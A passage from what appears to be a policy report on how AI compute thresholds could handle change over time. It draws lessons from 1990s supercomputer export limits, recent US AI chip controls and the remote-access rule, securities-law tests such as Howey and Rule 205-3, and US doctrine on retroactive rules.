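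The 1996 increase, made before the law, also had weak support. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found that the increase relied on a Stanford University study that claimed, without evidence, that high-performance computers had become impossible to control. In related testimony, GAO concluded that tier 3 countries couldn't freely get computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers.

In a December 2001 report to Congress, the government justified the jump to 190,000 by predicting that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors would be widely available by early 2002. GAO contacted the ten companies the report had named as makers of such servers and found that only Unisys was producing one and some of the others had no plans to. Commerce officials said they hadn't formally studied foreign availability because the industry had made its case informally.

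GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) also found that limits on single machines were ineffective because buyers could link uncontrolled computers into clusters, which weakens the case that the limits rose too fast. Clusters of readily available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS when the licence limit was 28,000. Officials at Los Alamos National Laboratory told GAO that the expertise to build clusters existed worldwide, although running one was harder than building it. The State Department later used clustering to defend the 2002 increase, but a Defense Department analysis had concluded that a cluster could not match a single powerful machine.

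A training threshold avoids part of this problem because it applies to the total operations in a run, however many machines perform them. The problem remains when a customer splits a run across several suppliers, because none of them can see the total.

### Changing the unit took longer than changing the number

GAO reported in 2000 that government experts and the industry considered MTOPS outdated. The government took until April 2006 to replace the metric because it first had to review the alternatives, test them against its own computing needs, and get agreement from the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 states that coordinates export controls.

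The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that the old unit, MTOPS, overweighted short, low-precision calculations and so overstated some machines' scientific ability by up to a factor of two. It also did not distinguish clusters of ordinary processors from vector computers, specialised machines that apply one instruction to many numbers at once and had greater military value.

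The new measure, adjusted peak performance, counts only high-precision arithmetic and multiplies the speed of each processor by a weight:

APP = Σ (W × R)

The formula multiplied each processor's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by a weight of 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for others. The limit for a computer's weighted total was 0.75, which a vector computer reached at about 0.83 trillion operations per second and a machine with ordinary processors at 2.5 trillion. The weights were rough averages from performance tests, much like the multipliers that effective compute would need. Officials could set them in advance because they depended on the type of processor, not on a customer's private methods.

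Officials also had to convert many smaller limits elsewhere in the regulations. They looked for a chip that matched the old limit, calculated its score in the new unit and rounded up. In the process, BIS found that it had "repeatedly overlooked" a figure of 500 MTOPS in a section on processing times as the main limit rose. When a threshold appears in several places, regulators can miss some of them each time they change it.

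GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the report on the new measure didn't fully meet the 1997 law's requirements either. The Bureau of Industry and Security raised the performance level again in 2016, according to its *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary*.

### Machines that had already left

When regulators relaxed a limit, the change could also apply to past sales. Some licences imposed lasting conditions on the exporter and the foreign buyer. Under the 1994 rule, those conditions ended once the same computer could be exported without an individual licence, though the parties stayed liable for earlier violations.

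When regulators tightened a limit, they usually left past sales alone and included a savings clause, which briefly exempted goods already being shipped. The rule that carried out the 1997 law, published in the Federal Register (1998), took effect on 3 February 1998. Computers already on the dock, aboard a ship or on the way to a port under an actual order could leave without notice until the end of 17 February. The 1994 rule had a similar clause with a deadline of 24 March, a month after it took effect. Neither clause covered a computer still in the warehouse, even if the exporter had a signed order for it, although in 1985 Congress had given some protection to contracts signed before certain export controls.

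A computer already abroad could also come back under export controls if its owner wanted to upgrade it. The 1998 rule required notice before anyone exported parts that they knew would raise an earlier machine above 2,000 MTOPS. This requirement applied to the new parts, so the regulator didn't have to reopen the original sale. A similar rule could work for a hosting contract in which the customer keeps adding better chips to the same building.

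Checking on delivered computers was difficult. The 1997 law told the Commerce Department to verify every computer above the notice level that went to tier 3 countries after the law passed. McLoughlin and Fergusson cite January 2002 testimony that about 700 inspections were outstanding, some of them for computers no longer advanced enough to need control, and that Chinese authorities had denied access to others.

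The United States found it even harder to get a computer back. Russia obtained 16 IBM computers in breach of US licence rules and installed them at a nuclear weapons centre. The United States demanded their return, but after two years of negotiation it settled for having them moved to a new commercial computing centre in the same city. It did recover a Sun Microsystems computer from a Chinese military institute in 1997. Both cases began with an alleged violation, so the United States had a stronger claim than it would have had over a computer sold lawfully.

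### Chips designed to fit the rules

In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) created controls on advanced AI chips and on computers that contain them. The rule covered a chip only if its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The A100 met both thresholds, with a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992 and a data exchange rate of exactly 600 gigabytes per second. BIS would refuse licences by default for most buyers in China, as ArentFox Schiff's *US Drops New Export Controls* (2022) explains.

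Nvidia responded with the A800, which calculated as fast as an A100 but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second, and then with the H800, a similarly modified version of its newer H100. Nvidia could sell both to China without a licence.

In October 2023 BIS dropped the data-exchange limit. A data-centre chip with a processing score of 4,800 now needed a licence regardless of its connections, so the rule covered the A800 and H800 even though Nvidia hadn't changed them. Partly in response to the clustering problem of the 1990s, BIS also made it harder to get around the limit by combining many small chips. It did this by adding a measure of performance density, the processing score divided by the chip's area. Some less powerful chips could still go to China under an exception that gave BIS 25 days to review a notice, according to Export Compliance Daily's *New BIS Chip FAQs Tackle Advanced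 Computing Notification, US Persons Controls* (2024).

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for "Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items"* (2023) gives 17 November as the new rules' effective date. But on 23 October the government told Nvidia that the licence requirement for its most powerful data-centre chips applied immediately.

Nvidia then designed the H20 for the new limits. Its processing score was 2,368, just under the 2,400 threshold for one of the lower tests, and its density was also just below the relevant cutoff. But it had fast memory, which is especially useful for running a trained model. On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia by letter that it would need a licence to sell the H20, or any chip with similar memory or connection speeds, to China. BIS can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter without first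 amending the published list.

In the quarter when the requirement took effect, Nvidia sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s before it had to stop, and was unable to ship another $2.5 billion worth. It recorded a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and for commitments to buy from its own suppliers. The letter blocked Nvidia's sales but didn't release it from those commitments. A company that rents out computing power could be in the same position if a new rule barred it from serving a customer while it still owed money for chips and buildings.

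The controls have also loosened at times. In January 2026, BIS moved chips comparable to Nvidia's H200 from presumed refusal to case-by-case review for export to China (Loveless, 2026, *BIS Opens Door for Nvidia H200 & AMD MI325X Exports to China*). The H200's processing score is more than six times the H20's. A supplier signing a five-year contract in 2025 could not have assumed that the controls on a chip would only tighten or only loosen.

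### Existing chips, licences and repairs

The 2023 rule barred new sales of H800s to China without a licence, but companies there could keep the ones they had because there was no further transaction for export law to regulate. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in 2024, after BIS had tightened the limits. The chips remained useful as training methods improved.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2022) also says that licences issued before the October 2022 rule remained valid until they expired, unless the bureau suspended, revoked or added conditions to a particular one. A foreign person who had lawfully received controlled technology could keep using it without a new licence, but needed one to receive different technology, even if it fell under the same classification code.

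The 2022 rule required Americans to get a licence before servicing certain equipment at advanced chip factories in China, including equipment that US export law didn't otherwise cover. A factory could therefore keep a machine it had bought lawfully but lose the engineers who maintained it. BIS gave some companies individual permission to continue operating. Over time, restricting the servicing of a long-lived asset can have much the same effect as restricting its use.

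### A threshold tied to open models

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule. It required licences to export advanced chips to any country, with some exceptions, and controlled the weights of AI models for the first time. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that the control on weights covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and that BIS had chosen training compute as a reasonable proxy for performance.

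The control didn't apply to open-weight models. It also left out closed models less powerful than the most powerful open-weight one, since a foreign buyer could simply download the better model. If "powerful" is measured by training compute, the threshold works out as

T = max(10^26, C_open)

where C_open is the compute used to train the leading open-weight model. While that model was below 10^26, the threshold would stay at 10^26. If someone released an open model trained with 3 × 10^26, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would leave control that day, with no decision from BIS. In practice, the threshold could only rise, because published weights are almost impossible to withdraw.

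This automatic adjustment used the same reasoning as the foreign-availability tests of the 1990s, but it depended on an event anyone could observe. It suited a rule meant to keep valuable models out of foreign hands. It would work poorly in a rule meant to limit danger, because the release of a dangerous open model would free some closed models from control even though they were no less risky than before.

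Better training methods cause another problem. Suppose an open model trained with 10^25 operations outperforms a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26. If BIS compares the models by compute, the threshold stays where it was and the closed model still needs a licence. The closed model is exempt if BIS compares them by performance, but BIS would then have to choose a test, as it would with effective compute.

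The rule would have affected cloud contracts through the model weights trained under them. Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework* describes a warning to US cloud companies about training an advanced model for the American subsidiary of a foreign company and handing over the weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* lists this among the "red flags" that should prompt a supplier to examine a customer more closely. The date of the cloud contract wouldn't have mattered, since the concern was what the customer trained and where the weights went.

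BIS never enforced the rule. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, it announced that it would rescind the rule and that it had told staff to ignore it. But GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) found a year later that the rule was still legally in effect, because BIS hadn't completed the formal steps to repeal it. GAO also concluded that the announcement was itself a rule, which BIS should have submitted to Congress.

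The unfinished repeal created doubt about older controls. Since November 2023, sellers had needed a licence to supply advanced chips to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, even if the chips were going to a third country. For the most powerful chips, the Diffusion Rule had moved this requirement to another part of the regulations, and exporters asked whether the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was still enforcing it. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, stated that it was.

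Some data centres might by then have received chips without a required licence, and General Prohibition Ten could have made it unlawful to run them. The guidance therefore added that, "until further notice", "bona fide operators" didn't have to stop using, storing or servicing their chips because of it. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's New Enforcement Guidance Clarifies License Requirement for Exports* (2026) reads this as covering chips that arrived without a valid licence.

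This is a weak form of grandfathering. BIS can end it at any time, and Holland & Knight (2026) notes that the guidance doesn't define a bona fide operator. Operators can keep their existing business for now, but Baker McKenzie (2026) advises them to reassess their duties whenever they accept a new customer, expand capacity or change a service.

Commerce formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026, according to Gayed (2026), *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*. For about eighteen months before that, companies had been planning around a rule that was still in the regulations but that the government had promised not to apply.

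### Controlling remote access through the chips

Since 2009 BIS had taken the position that renting out computing power was not in itself an export. A company in China could therefore rent chips in Malaysia that it couldn't lawfully import. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule to close this route. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general.)

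The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying US-headquartered companies. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, says the rule means much closer scrutiny of sales to third-party data centres.

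Suppose the 3,000 A100s from the earlier example are in Malaysia, where an operator lawfully installed them in 2024 and rents them to a Chinese company until 2029. Under the general definitions, continuing to own the chips and rent them to the same customer for the same use is not a new transaction. But if the operator buys another 1,000 chips for the data centre, the seller will need a licence. Selling the old chips to another Malaysian company could also require one. Reassigning chips from a local bank to the Chinese customer might count as a change of end use, even if the chips don't move. A transition provision or a broader definition in the new rule could change these answers.

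The rule therefore puts most pressure on operators that want to grow, and less on those that already have all the chips they need. An operator that needs new chips every year may drop a Chinese customer to protect its supply, even if the existing contract is lawful.

### How far the comparison holds

The computer thresholds of the 1990s usually rose because fast computers had become common, but a threshold meant to track the compute needed for a dangerous capability would fall as training methods improved. Raising a limit frees people from duties, so regulators then rarely had to decide how much time to give those who had relied on the old limit. The experience is mainly useful for showing how quickly officials could act and what evidence they used. They could change a number in months but needed years to change the unit of measurement, and they often relied on the industry's forecasts.

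The AI chip rules are a closer match because they imposed controls on products that companies had already designed and sold. But BIS tightened the limits in response to new chips and loopholes, not better algorithms. The limits are based on hardware, so none of those described here falls automatically as algorithms improve.

It's also harder to stop the use of a chip abroad than to close a cloud account. To stop a chip in another country, the United States may need the owner's cooperation, help from the local government, or control over parts and repairs. A cloud supplier can end a customer's access in the middle of a contract. Export controls leave everything before the next transaction alone partly because chips are hard to recover, and a regulator who copied that approach for cloud services would be accepting the same limit. The regulator would also have to decide what counts as the next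 transaction, since a customer with a five-year reservation may start dozens of training runs without signing anything new.

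## How does securities law treat assets, companies and contracts whose status changes?

In US securities law, an asset or a company can change category without any change to the statute, whereas a chip moves into a stricter export category when officials rewrite a list. A digital token can stop being covered by the law once its developers finish the work they promised investors, and a private company can acquire reporting duties by gaining shareholders. A securities rule for investment advisers also combines a threshold that changes on a schedule with protection for contracts signed under the old figure.

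### Citrus groves and the Howey test

A security is an investment such as a share or a bond. Anyone who offers securities to the American public has to register the offer with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and disclose a good deal about it, or qualify for an exemption. Congress listed many things that count as securities but did not define one of them, the "investment contract", so the Supreme Court defined it in 1946.

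The U.S. Supreme Court's *S. E. C. v. Howey Co* concerned citrus groves in Lake County, Florida. Howey planted about 500 acres a year, kept half and offered the other half to the public. Buyers received title to a strip of land, and most also signed a service contract, usually for ten years, under which a sister company tended the trees and sold the fruit. The typical buyer lived outside Florida and had no experience of growing oranges. Although buyers received title to land, the Court held that Howey was selling investments in its citrus business.

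Under the resulting Howey test, a deal is an investment contract if someone invests money in a common enterprise and reasonably expects profits from other people's efforts. Those efforts must be managerial work that affects whether the enterprise succeeds, so clerical work isn't enough. Courts have since found investment contracts in sales of beavers, chinchillas and Scotch whisky, according to *Application of the Federal Securities Laws to Certain Types of Crypto Assets* (2026), by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). None of these is inherently a security. An acre of orange trees is farmland if a farmer buys it to farm, but it is part of an investment contract if the seller promises to run it for the buyer's profit.

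Under the same reasoning, an ordinary product can become a security. In the *Gary Plastic* case of 1985, a federal appeals court treated bank certificates of deposit as securities because Merrill Lynch had sold them together with its own services, including a market where customers could resell them.

A test like this has no number that can go out of date, as the 10^25 FLOP threshold can, but nobody can calculate its result in advance. A developer can estimate its training compute before starting a run, while a seller may have to wait for a judge to decide whether it is offering an investment contract.

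### One token, several kinds of sale

The hardest recent cases under the Howey test involve crypto tokens. A token is a unit recorded on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. Developers often sell tokens to pay for a network they haven't built yet, and buyers then depend on the developers much as Howey's customers depended on the company. Once independent people are running the network, buyers may no longer depend on the developers or anyone else.

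William Hinman, then head of the SEC division that oversees company disclosures, addressed this possibility in a June 2018 speech. IAS Plus' *Digital Asset Transactions* (2018) records that he shifted the question from whether a token is a security to whether someone could later sell it in a way that is not a securities offering, which he thought was possible. Ropes & Gray's *SEC Director Hinman’s Remarks Confirm that Ether and Bitcoin Are Not Securities* (2018) reports that Hinman placed ether and bitcoin outside securities law. His reasoning covered tokens that people use to buy goods or services on a "sufficiently decentralized" network. According to the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Latham & Watkins Discusses SEC Official’s Analysis of Digital Assets as Securities* (2018), a token that gave its holder a financial interest in a business would remain a security however the network developed.

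Hinman gave no measure of sufficient decentralisation and no date on which a network reaches it, so a token holder could accept his argument and still not know whether a particular token had changed status. The speech was also one official's view and did not bind the SEC's commissioners or the courts.

In the SEC's lawsuit against Ripple, the company behind a token called XRP, the court's ruling depended on how Ripple had distributed the token. Ripple had sold about $729 million worth directly to institutions under written contracts. In July 2023 Judge Analisa Torres held that these sales were investment contracts, because the buyers would have understood that Ripple would use their money to make XRP more valuable. Ripple had also sold about $757 million worth on exchanges, where buyers couldn't tell whether their money was going to Ripple or to another seller. Torres held that these sales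 were not investment contracts, and she held the same for transfers to employees and other recipients who paid no money.

So an identical token could be part of a security in one sale but not in another on the same day. Less than three weeks later, Judge Jed Rakoff of the same court rejected the distinction between direct and exchange sales in a case against another crypto company, Terraform Labs. Ripple and the SEC dropped their appeals in August 2025, which left in place a $125 million penalty for the institutional sales. No appeals court settled the disagreement in that case.

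A compute law could also classify identical chips by the circumstances of each supply, such as what the customer intends to train. But a cloud supplier would have to classify its customer during the work, usually without seeing the customer's code or data, whereas Torres could study Ripple's contracts and marketing years after the sales.

### When does an investment contract end?

The SEC's current position dates from the joint release of March 2026, which replaced its staff's 2019 guidance. Under the release, most tokens are not themselves securities, but an issuer creates an investment contract if it persuades people to buy by promising managerial work from which they can reasonably expect to profit. The promise has to reach buyers before or at the time of sale. New promises made after a sale don't turn it into a securities sale.

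A token separates from its investment contract when buyers can no longer reasonably connect it with those promises. This can happen because the issuer has kept the promises, has publicly abandoned the project, or has been silent for so long that nobody still expects it to do the work.

Suppose an issuer sells a token in January 2026 and promises to build a payment network with three named features. While buyers still expect that work, resales of the token can be securities transactions. The law firm Cahill stresses that this includes resales between people with no relationship to the project. In June 2027 the issuer finishes the features and announces it. The investment contract then ends, and people can trade the token outside securities law. But the issuer remains liable for the January sale if it should have been registered and wasn't.

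In 2022 a federal court held that the company LBRY had sold its tokens, LBRY Credits, as unregistered securities. The company later announced that it was closing. In 2026 the SEC and CFTC listed the credits among "digital commodities", tokens that derive their value from a working network and from supply and demand. Both decisions can be correct, because the court ruled on how LBRY had sold the tokens and the agencies classified what the tokens are now.

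The agencies judge whether an issuer has kept its promises by how the issuer described them. If it promised decentralisation, for example, they use its own definition of the word. This gives issuers a reason to promise something modest and precise that they can complete quickly. Very vague promises may fall outside securities law altogether, because the agencies think buyers can't reasonably expect profits from a plan with no milestones or funding. The fraud rules still apply wherever an investment contract exists. Davis Polk, another law firm, thinks the most prominent open question is when, and for how long, a token stays subject to an investment contract.

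In August 2026 the SEC proposed a more definite way to establish that a token's investment contract has ended. *Regulation Crypto Assets* (2026) would exempt some token offerings from registration, up to $5 million over four years or $75 million in any twelve months, and would add a safe harbour for tokens whose investment contracts have ended. An issuer could certify that it had completed its promised work or permanently stopped it. *SEC Proposes Tailored Exemptions for Cryptoasset Offerings* (2026) explains that the SEC could still challenge the certificate. Croke Fairchild's *SEC Proposes “Regulation Crypto Assets”* (2026) adds that issuers would file the certificate on a new Form TR, and warns them not to rely on the proposal before the SEC adopts it. The Federal Register notice gave the public until 20 October to comment.

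Filing a form would give everyone a date to look up, which a test based on reasonable expectations can't do. But the party with the most to gain from the change would be declaring it. For compute, the equivalent would be a developer certifying that its model was no longer dangerous, and the regulator could object later.

Congress has considered its own version, the Clarity Act, which would create a certification process for "mature blockchain systems" and move oversight of their tokens from the SEC to the CFTC, according to a legislation tracker's summary (Amendment, *Digital Asset Market Clarity Act of 2025*, 2025). The House passed the bill by 294 votes to 134 in July 2025 (Finance Magnates, *CLARITY Act Draft Gets Green Light in Senate*), and the Senate Banking Committee approved a version in May 2026. But the bill needed 60 votes to advance in the full Senate, and on 15 September it got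 49, with 50 against (EconoTimes, *Lummis Says CLARITY Act Would Address Crypto Market Abuse After Senate Setback*, 2026). It still hadn't passed in mid-November, when Daodu's *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over* (2026) considered its chances before January.

In the GENIUS Act of July 2025, Congress excluded certain stablecoins (tokens designed to hold a steady value against a currency such as the dollar) from the definition of a security if they come from an approved American issuer. The exclusion takes effect no later than 18 January 2027. For other tokens, whether and when an investment contract ends still depends on the Howey test and how the agencies interpret it, and a later SEC could interpret it differently.

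### Companies that grow into new duties

Securities law often uses numerical thresholds to decide how to treat a company. Under section 12(g) of the Securities Exchange Act, a private company has to register its shares with the SEC, and then publish regular reports, if it has more than $10 million in assets and its shares have either at least 2,000 holders or at least 500 holders who are not "accredited investors", a category based mainly on wealth. Employees who received their shares as pay generally don't count as holders.

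A company must check its assets and number of shareholders on the last day of its financial year, and it then has 120 days to register if it is over the limits. A company might pass the 2,000-holder limit in March 2026, but if it is back down to 1,900 on 31 December, it does not have to register for that year. If it still has 2,100 holders and enough assets on that day, it has until 30 April 2027. Because the date is fixed, managers know months ahead when the next test will come. In January 2011, when the limit was 500 holders of any kind, Facebook announced that it expected to pass it that year and to begin publishing financial reports by the end of April 2012.

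The threshold for ending registration is lower than the threshold for requiring it. A company can usually end its registration only when it has fewer than 300 holders, or fewer than 500 if its assets have also stayed at or below $10 million for three years. This gap prevents a company near the registration threshold from gaining and losing its duties every year. A compute rule could use a similar gap for developers whose spending fluctuates around a threshold.

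A yearly test date works for shareholders and assets because they are still there on the day of the test, but a training run may start and finish between tests. A customer with the 3,000-chip contract could complete the pre-training of a model like DeepSeek's V3 within a few months, so it could fit more than one such run between test dates. An annual check would suit a rule about how many chips a company controls much better than a rule about what it trains with them.

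The 12(g) count may also differ from the number of actual investors, because the law counts the names on the company's books, and a broker that holds shares for a thousand clients may appear there as one name. An SEC rule lets regulators count the clients individually if the company knows that the arrangement's main purpose is to avoid registration. Compute suppliers would face the same difficulty with a reseller that books chips for many customers, or with one developer that books them through several companies.

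### A year to stop being an investment company

A company can also unintentionally become an investment company, the legal category that includes mutual funds. The Investment Company Act of 1940 generally covers a company if more than 40 per cent of its assets, excluding cash and US government securities, are investments such as minority stakes in other businesses. Registered investment companies face strict limits on borrowing and on dealings with their managers and owners, and most ordinary businesses couldn't operate under those limits.

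The percentage can rise because of a market price. A manufacturer might have $90 million of factories and other operating assets, and $50 million of shares in a listed start-up. The shares are 36 per cent of the total. If their price rises by half, they are worth $75 million and make up 45 per cent, although the manufacturer has bought nothing. This is quite close to what happens when algorithmic progress makes a fixed amount of compute more dangerous, since the owner may have done nothing to cause the change.

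Rule 3a-2 gives such a company up to a year to leave the category. Its board must record a formal decision that the company intends to return to a business other than investing, and the company's conduct must match. The year starts when the company crosses the 40 per cent line or when securities and cash together exceed half of its total assets, whichever happens first. A company can use the rule only once in any three years.

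Sometimes a company accepts the new status instead. After Yahoo sold its internet business to Verizon in 2017, its remaining assets were mostly shares in Alibaba. It renamed itself Altaba and registered as an investment company.

A company's failure to register when it should can affect its contracts, because the 1940 Act generally prevents a party from enforcing a contract that it made in violation of the Act, unless a court finds that enforcement would be fairer. A supplier therefore has a reason to ask about the company's status. Neither the EU's AI Act nor California's SB 53 gives compute suppliers such a reason.

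Rule 3a-2 works because the company can reverse its change in status by selling shares or buying a business. A developer that has accidentally trained a model past a threshold can reverse this by deleting the weights if it holds the only copy, but not if it has released them. A one-year delay also matters more in AI, because training methods keep improving during the grace period.

### A wealth limit that stood still

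Accredited investors can buy into private offerings, which come with much less disclosure than public ones. Since 1982, the SEC has treated wealth as the main sign that investors can look after themselves. A person qualifies with an income above $200,000, or above $300,000 together with a spouse, or with a net worth above $1 million. The only major tightening came in 2010, when Congress excluded the value of a person's main home from net worth.

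The dollar figures weren't indexed to inflation, and prices roughly tripled over the next forty years. SEC staff estimated in a 2023 review that 1.8 per cent of US households qualified in 1983 and 18.5 per cent, or about 24 million, in 2022. Some of these households were richer in real terms, but many qualified because inflation had reduced the value of a million dollars.

The drift also affected registration under section 12(g), which limits how many non-accredited shareholders a private company can have before it must register. As more people count as accredited, a company can have more shareholders without registering, even if the limit isn't amended.

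Some people don't regard the change as a mistake, because it gave more people access to private investments and gave young companies more potential backers. In 2020 the SEC kept the dollar limits but also let people qualify by holding certain professional finance licences. The SEC wants to know whether investors understand the risks, and a licence is more direct evidence of that than money is, much as a test of a model's abilities is more useful to an AI regulator than its training compute. However, investors have to pass an exam to get a licence, while they can check whether they meet a dollar limit by adding up their savings.

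The tenfold change here took about four decades, at roughly 6 per cent a year. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the compute language models need for a given capability falls 2.8-fold each year. At that rate, it falls tenfold in about 27 months.

### A wealth limit that moves

The limits for "qualified clients" developed differently. An investment adviser generally can't take a share of a client's profits as its fee, because that might encourage it to take excessive risks with the client's money. Rule 205-3 makes an exception for clients wealthy enough to accept the risk. A client can qualify by the amount of money it has placed with the adviser or by its net worth. Mondaq's *SEC Increases Qualified Client Thresholds Under Rule 205-3* (2026) notes that net worth excludes the client's home.

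The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires the SEC to review the accredited-investor definition every four years, though the SEC may leave it unchanged. The same law requires the SEC to adjust the qualified-client limits for inflation every five years. California's annual review of its definition of a frontier model is more like the accredited-investor review, because it ends in recommendations that the legislature can ignore.

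The SEC adjusts the limits mostly by arithmetic, applying a published price index and rounding the result to the nearest $100,000. In the first adjustment, it raised the limits from $750,000 under the adviser's management or $1.5 million in net worth to $1 million and $2 million, according to FindKnowDo's *Order Approving Adjustment for Inflation of the Dollar Amount Tests* (2011). In 2016 it raised only the net worth limit, by $100,000. In 2021 it raised both by that amount, to $1.1 million and $2.2 million, according to Waystone's *Adjustment for Inflation of the Dollar Amount Tests in Rule 205-3* (2021).

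The latest order appeared in the Federal Register (2026). The SEC gave notice on 27 March and allowed a month for hearing requests. Nobody made one, and on 29 June the limits became $1.4 million and $2.7 million. Advisers had about three months' warning of the exact figures and had known for years roughly when the change would come.

A higher limit could have made existing contracts unlawful, because the underlying statute forbids an adviser from performing a contract with a prohibited fee, as well as from entering into, extending or renewing one. Under Rule 205-3, the adviser only has to meet the conditions in force when it entered into the contract. Anyone who becomes a party later, including a new investor in certain private funds, has to meet the limits in force on the day they join.

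The table applies the rule to four invented clients, all of whom would have qualified under the 2021 limits.

| Client | Becomes a party | Money with the adviser | Net worth | Can the adviser take a share of profits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 June 2026 | $1.2 million | $2.0 million | Yes, including after 29 June |
| B | 1 July 2026 | $1.2 million | $2.0 million | No |
| C | 1 July 2026, joining a private fund that opened in 2022 | $0.3 million | $2.5 million | No |
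| D | 1 July 2026, joining the same fund | $1.5 million | $2.0 million | Yes |

A and B have identical finances and signed a month apart. C can't get the old terms just because the fund is old, even though investors with the same net worth who joined earlier can keep them. If A later withdraws half a million dollars, the adviser can still charge the fee, because the test applied immediately after A signed. The rule's wording refers only to people who *become* parties, so A could apparently also add money without meeting the new limit. In compute contracts, that would be a serious gap, because a customer might sign for 300 chips under an old threshold and then expand the same contract to 3,000.

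Protecting old contracts makes little difference because the limit moves slowly. A client who signed in 2025 with exactly $1.1 million is about a fifth below today's limit, and one who signed early in 2011 with $750,000 is less than a factor of two below it after fifteen years. By contrast, if a compute threshold starts at 10^26 FLOP and falls threefold a year, it is about 4 × 10^23 FLOP after five years. A customer whose old contract keeps the original 10^26 threshold can then train models with 243 times as much compute as a new customer before any duty applies. At Patel and Han's slower rate of 1.57-fold a year, the factor is still about 9.5.

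More fundamentally, the two adjustments correct for different things. Indexing offsets inflation, so the limit stays at about the same real level. A client who met the $1.1 million limit in 2021 was about as wealthy then, in real terms, as a client who meets the $1.4 million limit now. The 2021 client could bear the risk at signing, and a later inflation adjustment doesn't change that. With a compute contract, the risk on the signing date is a much poorer guide to the risk five years later.

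The rule for newcomers does not have this weakness. If a customer transferred its reserved chips to another developer, that developer could be required to meet the current threshold, regardless of the original contract's date. It is harder to decide how to treat the original customer's own new training runs, and Rule 205-3 has no equivalent of them.

### Losses that money can repair

Securities law can allow grace periods and keep old limits partly because most of the harm it deals with is financial. Someone who buys a security that should have been registered but wasn't can often sue to get the money back with interest. Suppose client B's $1.2 million grows by 10 per cent in a year, and an adviser unlawfully takes 20 per cent of the profit. The fee is $24,000, and a refund with interest would leave B about as well off as if the fee had never been charged.

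Compensation can fail even in finance. The collapse of Terraform's tokens in 2022 wiped out about $40 billion. The company agreed in 2024 to pay about $4.5 billion to settle the SEC's case, but it was already bankrupt. Still, the investors had put in a known amount, and the court could calculate their losses.

A securities regulator that lets an investment adviser keep an old client accepts the risk of a dispute over fees. If someone uses an AI model to make a biological weapon, the victims will probably have no contract with the developer or its compute supplier, and no payment will undo the deaths. With a compute contract, the risk depends on which duty the regulator postpones. A developer that publishes its safety framework four months late can usually correct the lapse, much as a company can file a late report. If it tests a model for dangerous abilities four months after releasing the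 weights, it may not find a problem until other people have copies.

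## When may a government apply a new rule to a contract already signed?

In both the United States and the European Union, lawmakers can usually regulate what the parties to an existing contract do after a new rule takes effect, even if the rule makes the contract much less valuable. They have far less freedom to punish what the parties did before then.

Suppose the customer of the 3,000-chip contract signed for five years in 2025 and finished a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. In 2027 a new law lowers the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP. A fine for the 2026 run would be retroactive, because it would change the legal consequences of something the customer can no longer undo. A licence requirement for a 2028 run would apply only to future conduct, although the customer might not have signed the contract if it had expected the requirement.

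### Completed events and disappointed plans

*Retroactivity of Legislation*, an encyclopedia entry, explains that American courts presume a law isn't retroactive unless the legislature has made clear that it is. The leading case, *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994), concerned Barbara Landgraf, who had suffered sexual harassment at work. While her case was on appeal, Congress gave victims of workplace discrimination a right to damages and a jury trial, but the Supreme Court held that these new rights didn't apply to her case. Justice Stevens asked whether the law would attach "new legal consequences to events completed before its enactment". A law does this if it takes away rights that people had when they acted, increases their liability for past conduct, or adds duties to transactions they have already completed.

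A law isn't retroactive merely because it upsets someone's plans. Justice Stevens gave the example of someone who has started building a casino when the government bans gambling. A company that reserved chips for training large models is in much the same position if the government later restricts large training runs.

Government agencies face stricter limits than Congress on making rules retroactive. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Bowen v. Georgetown University Hospital* (1988) concerned a formula that cut Medicare payments to some hospitals. The health department adopted the formula in 1981 without consulting the public, and a court struck it down for that reason. In 1984 the department consulted the public, adopted the same formula again, applied it to the earlier period and demanded more than $2 million back from seven hospitals. Justice Kennedy, writing for a unanimous Court, held that a general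 power to make rules doesn't allow an agency to make retroactive ones unless Congress has expressly given it that power.

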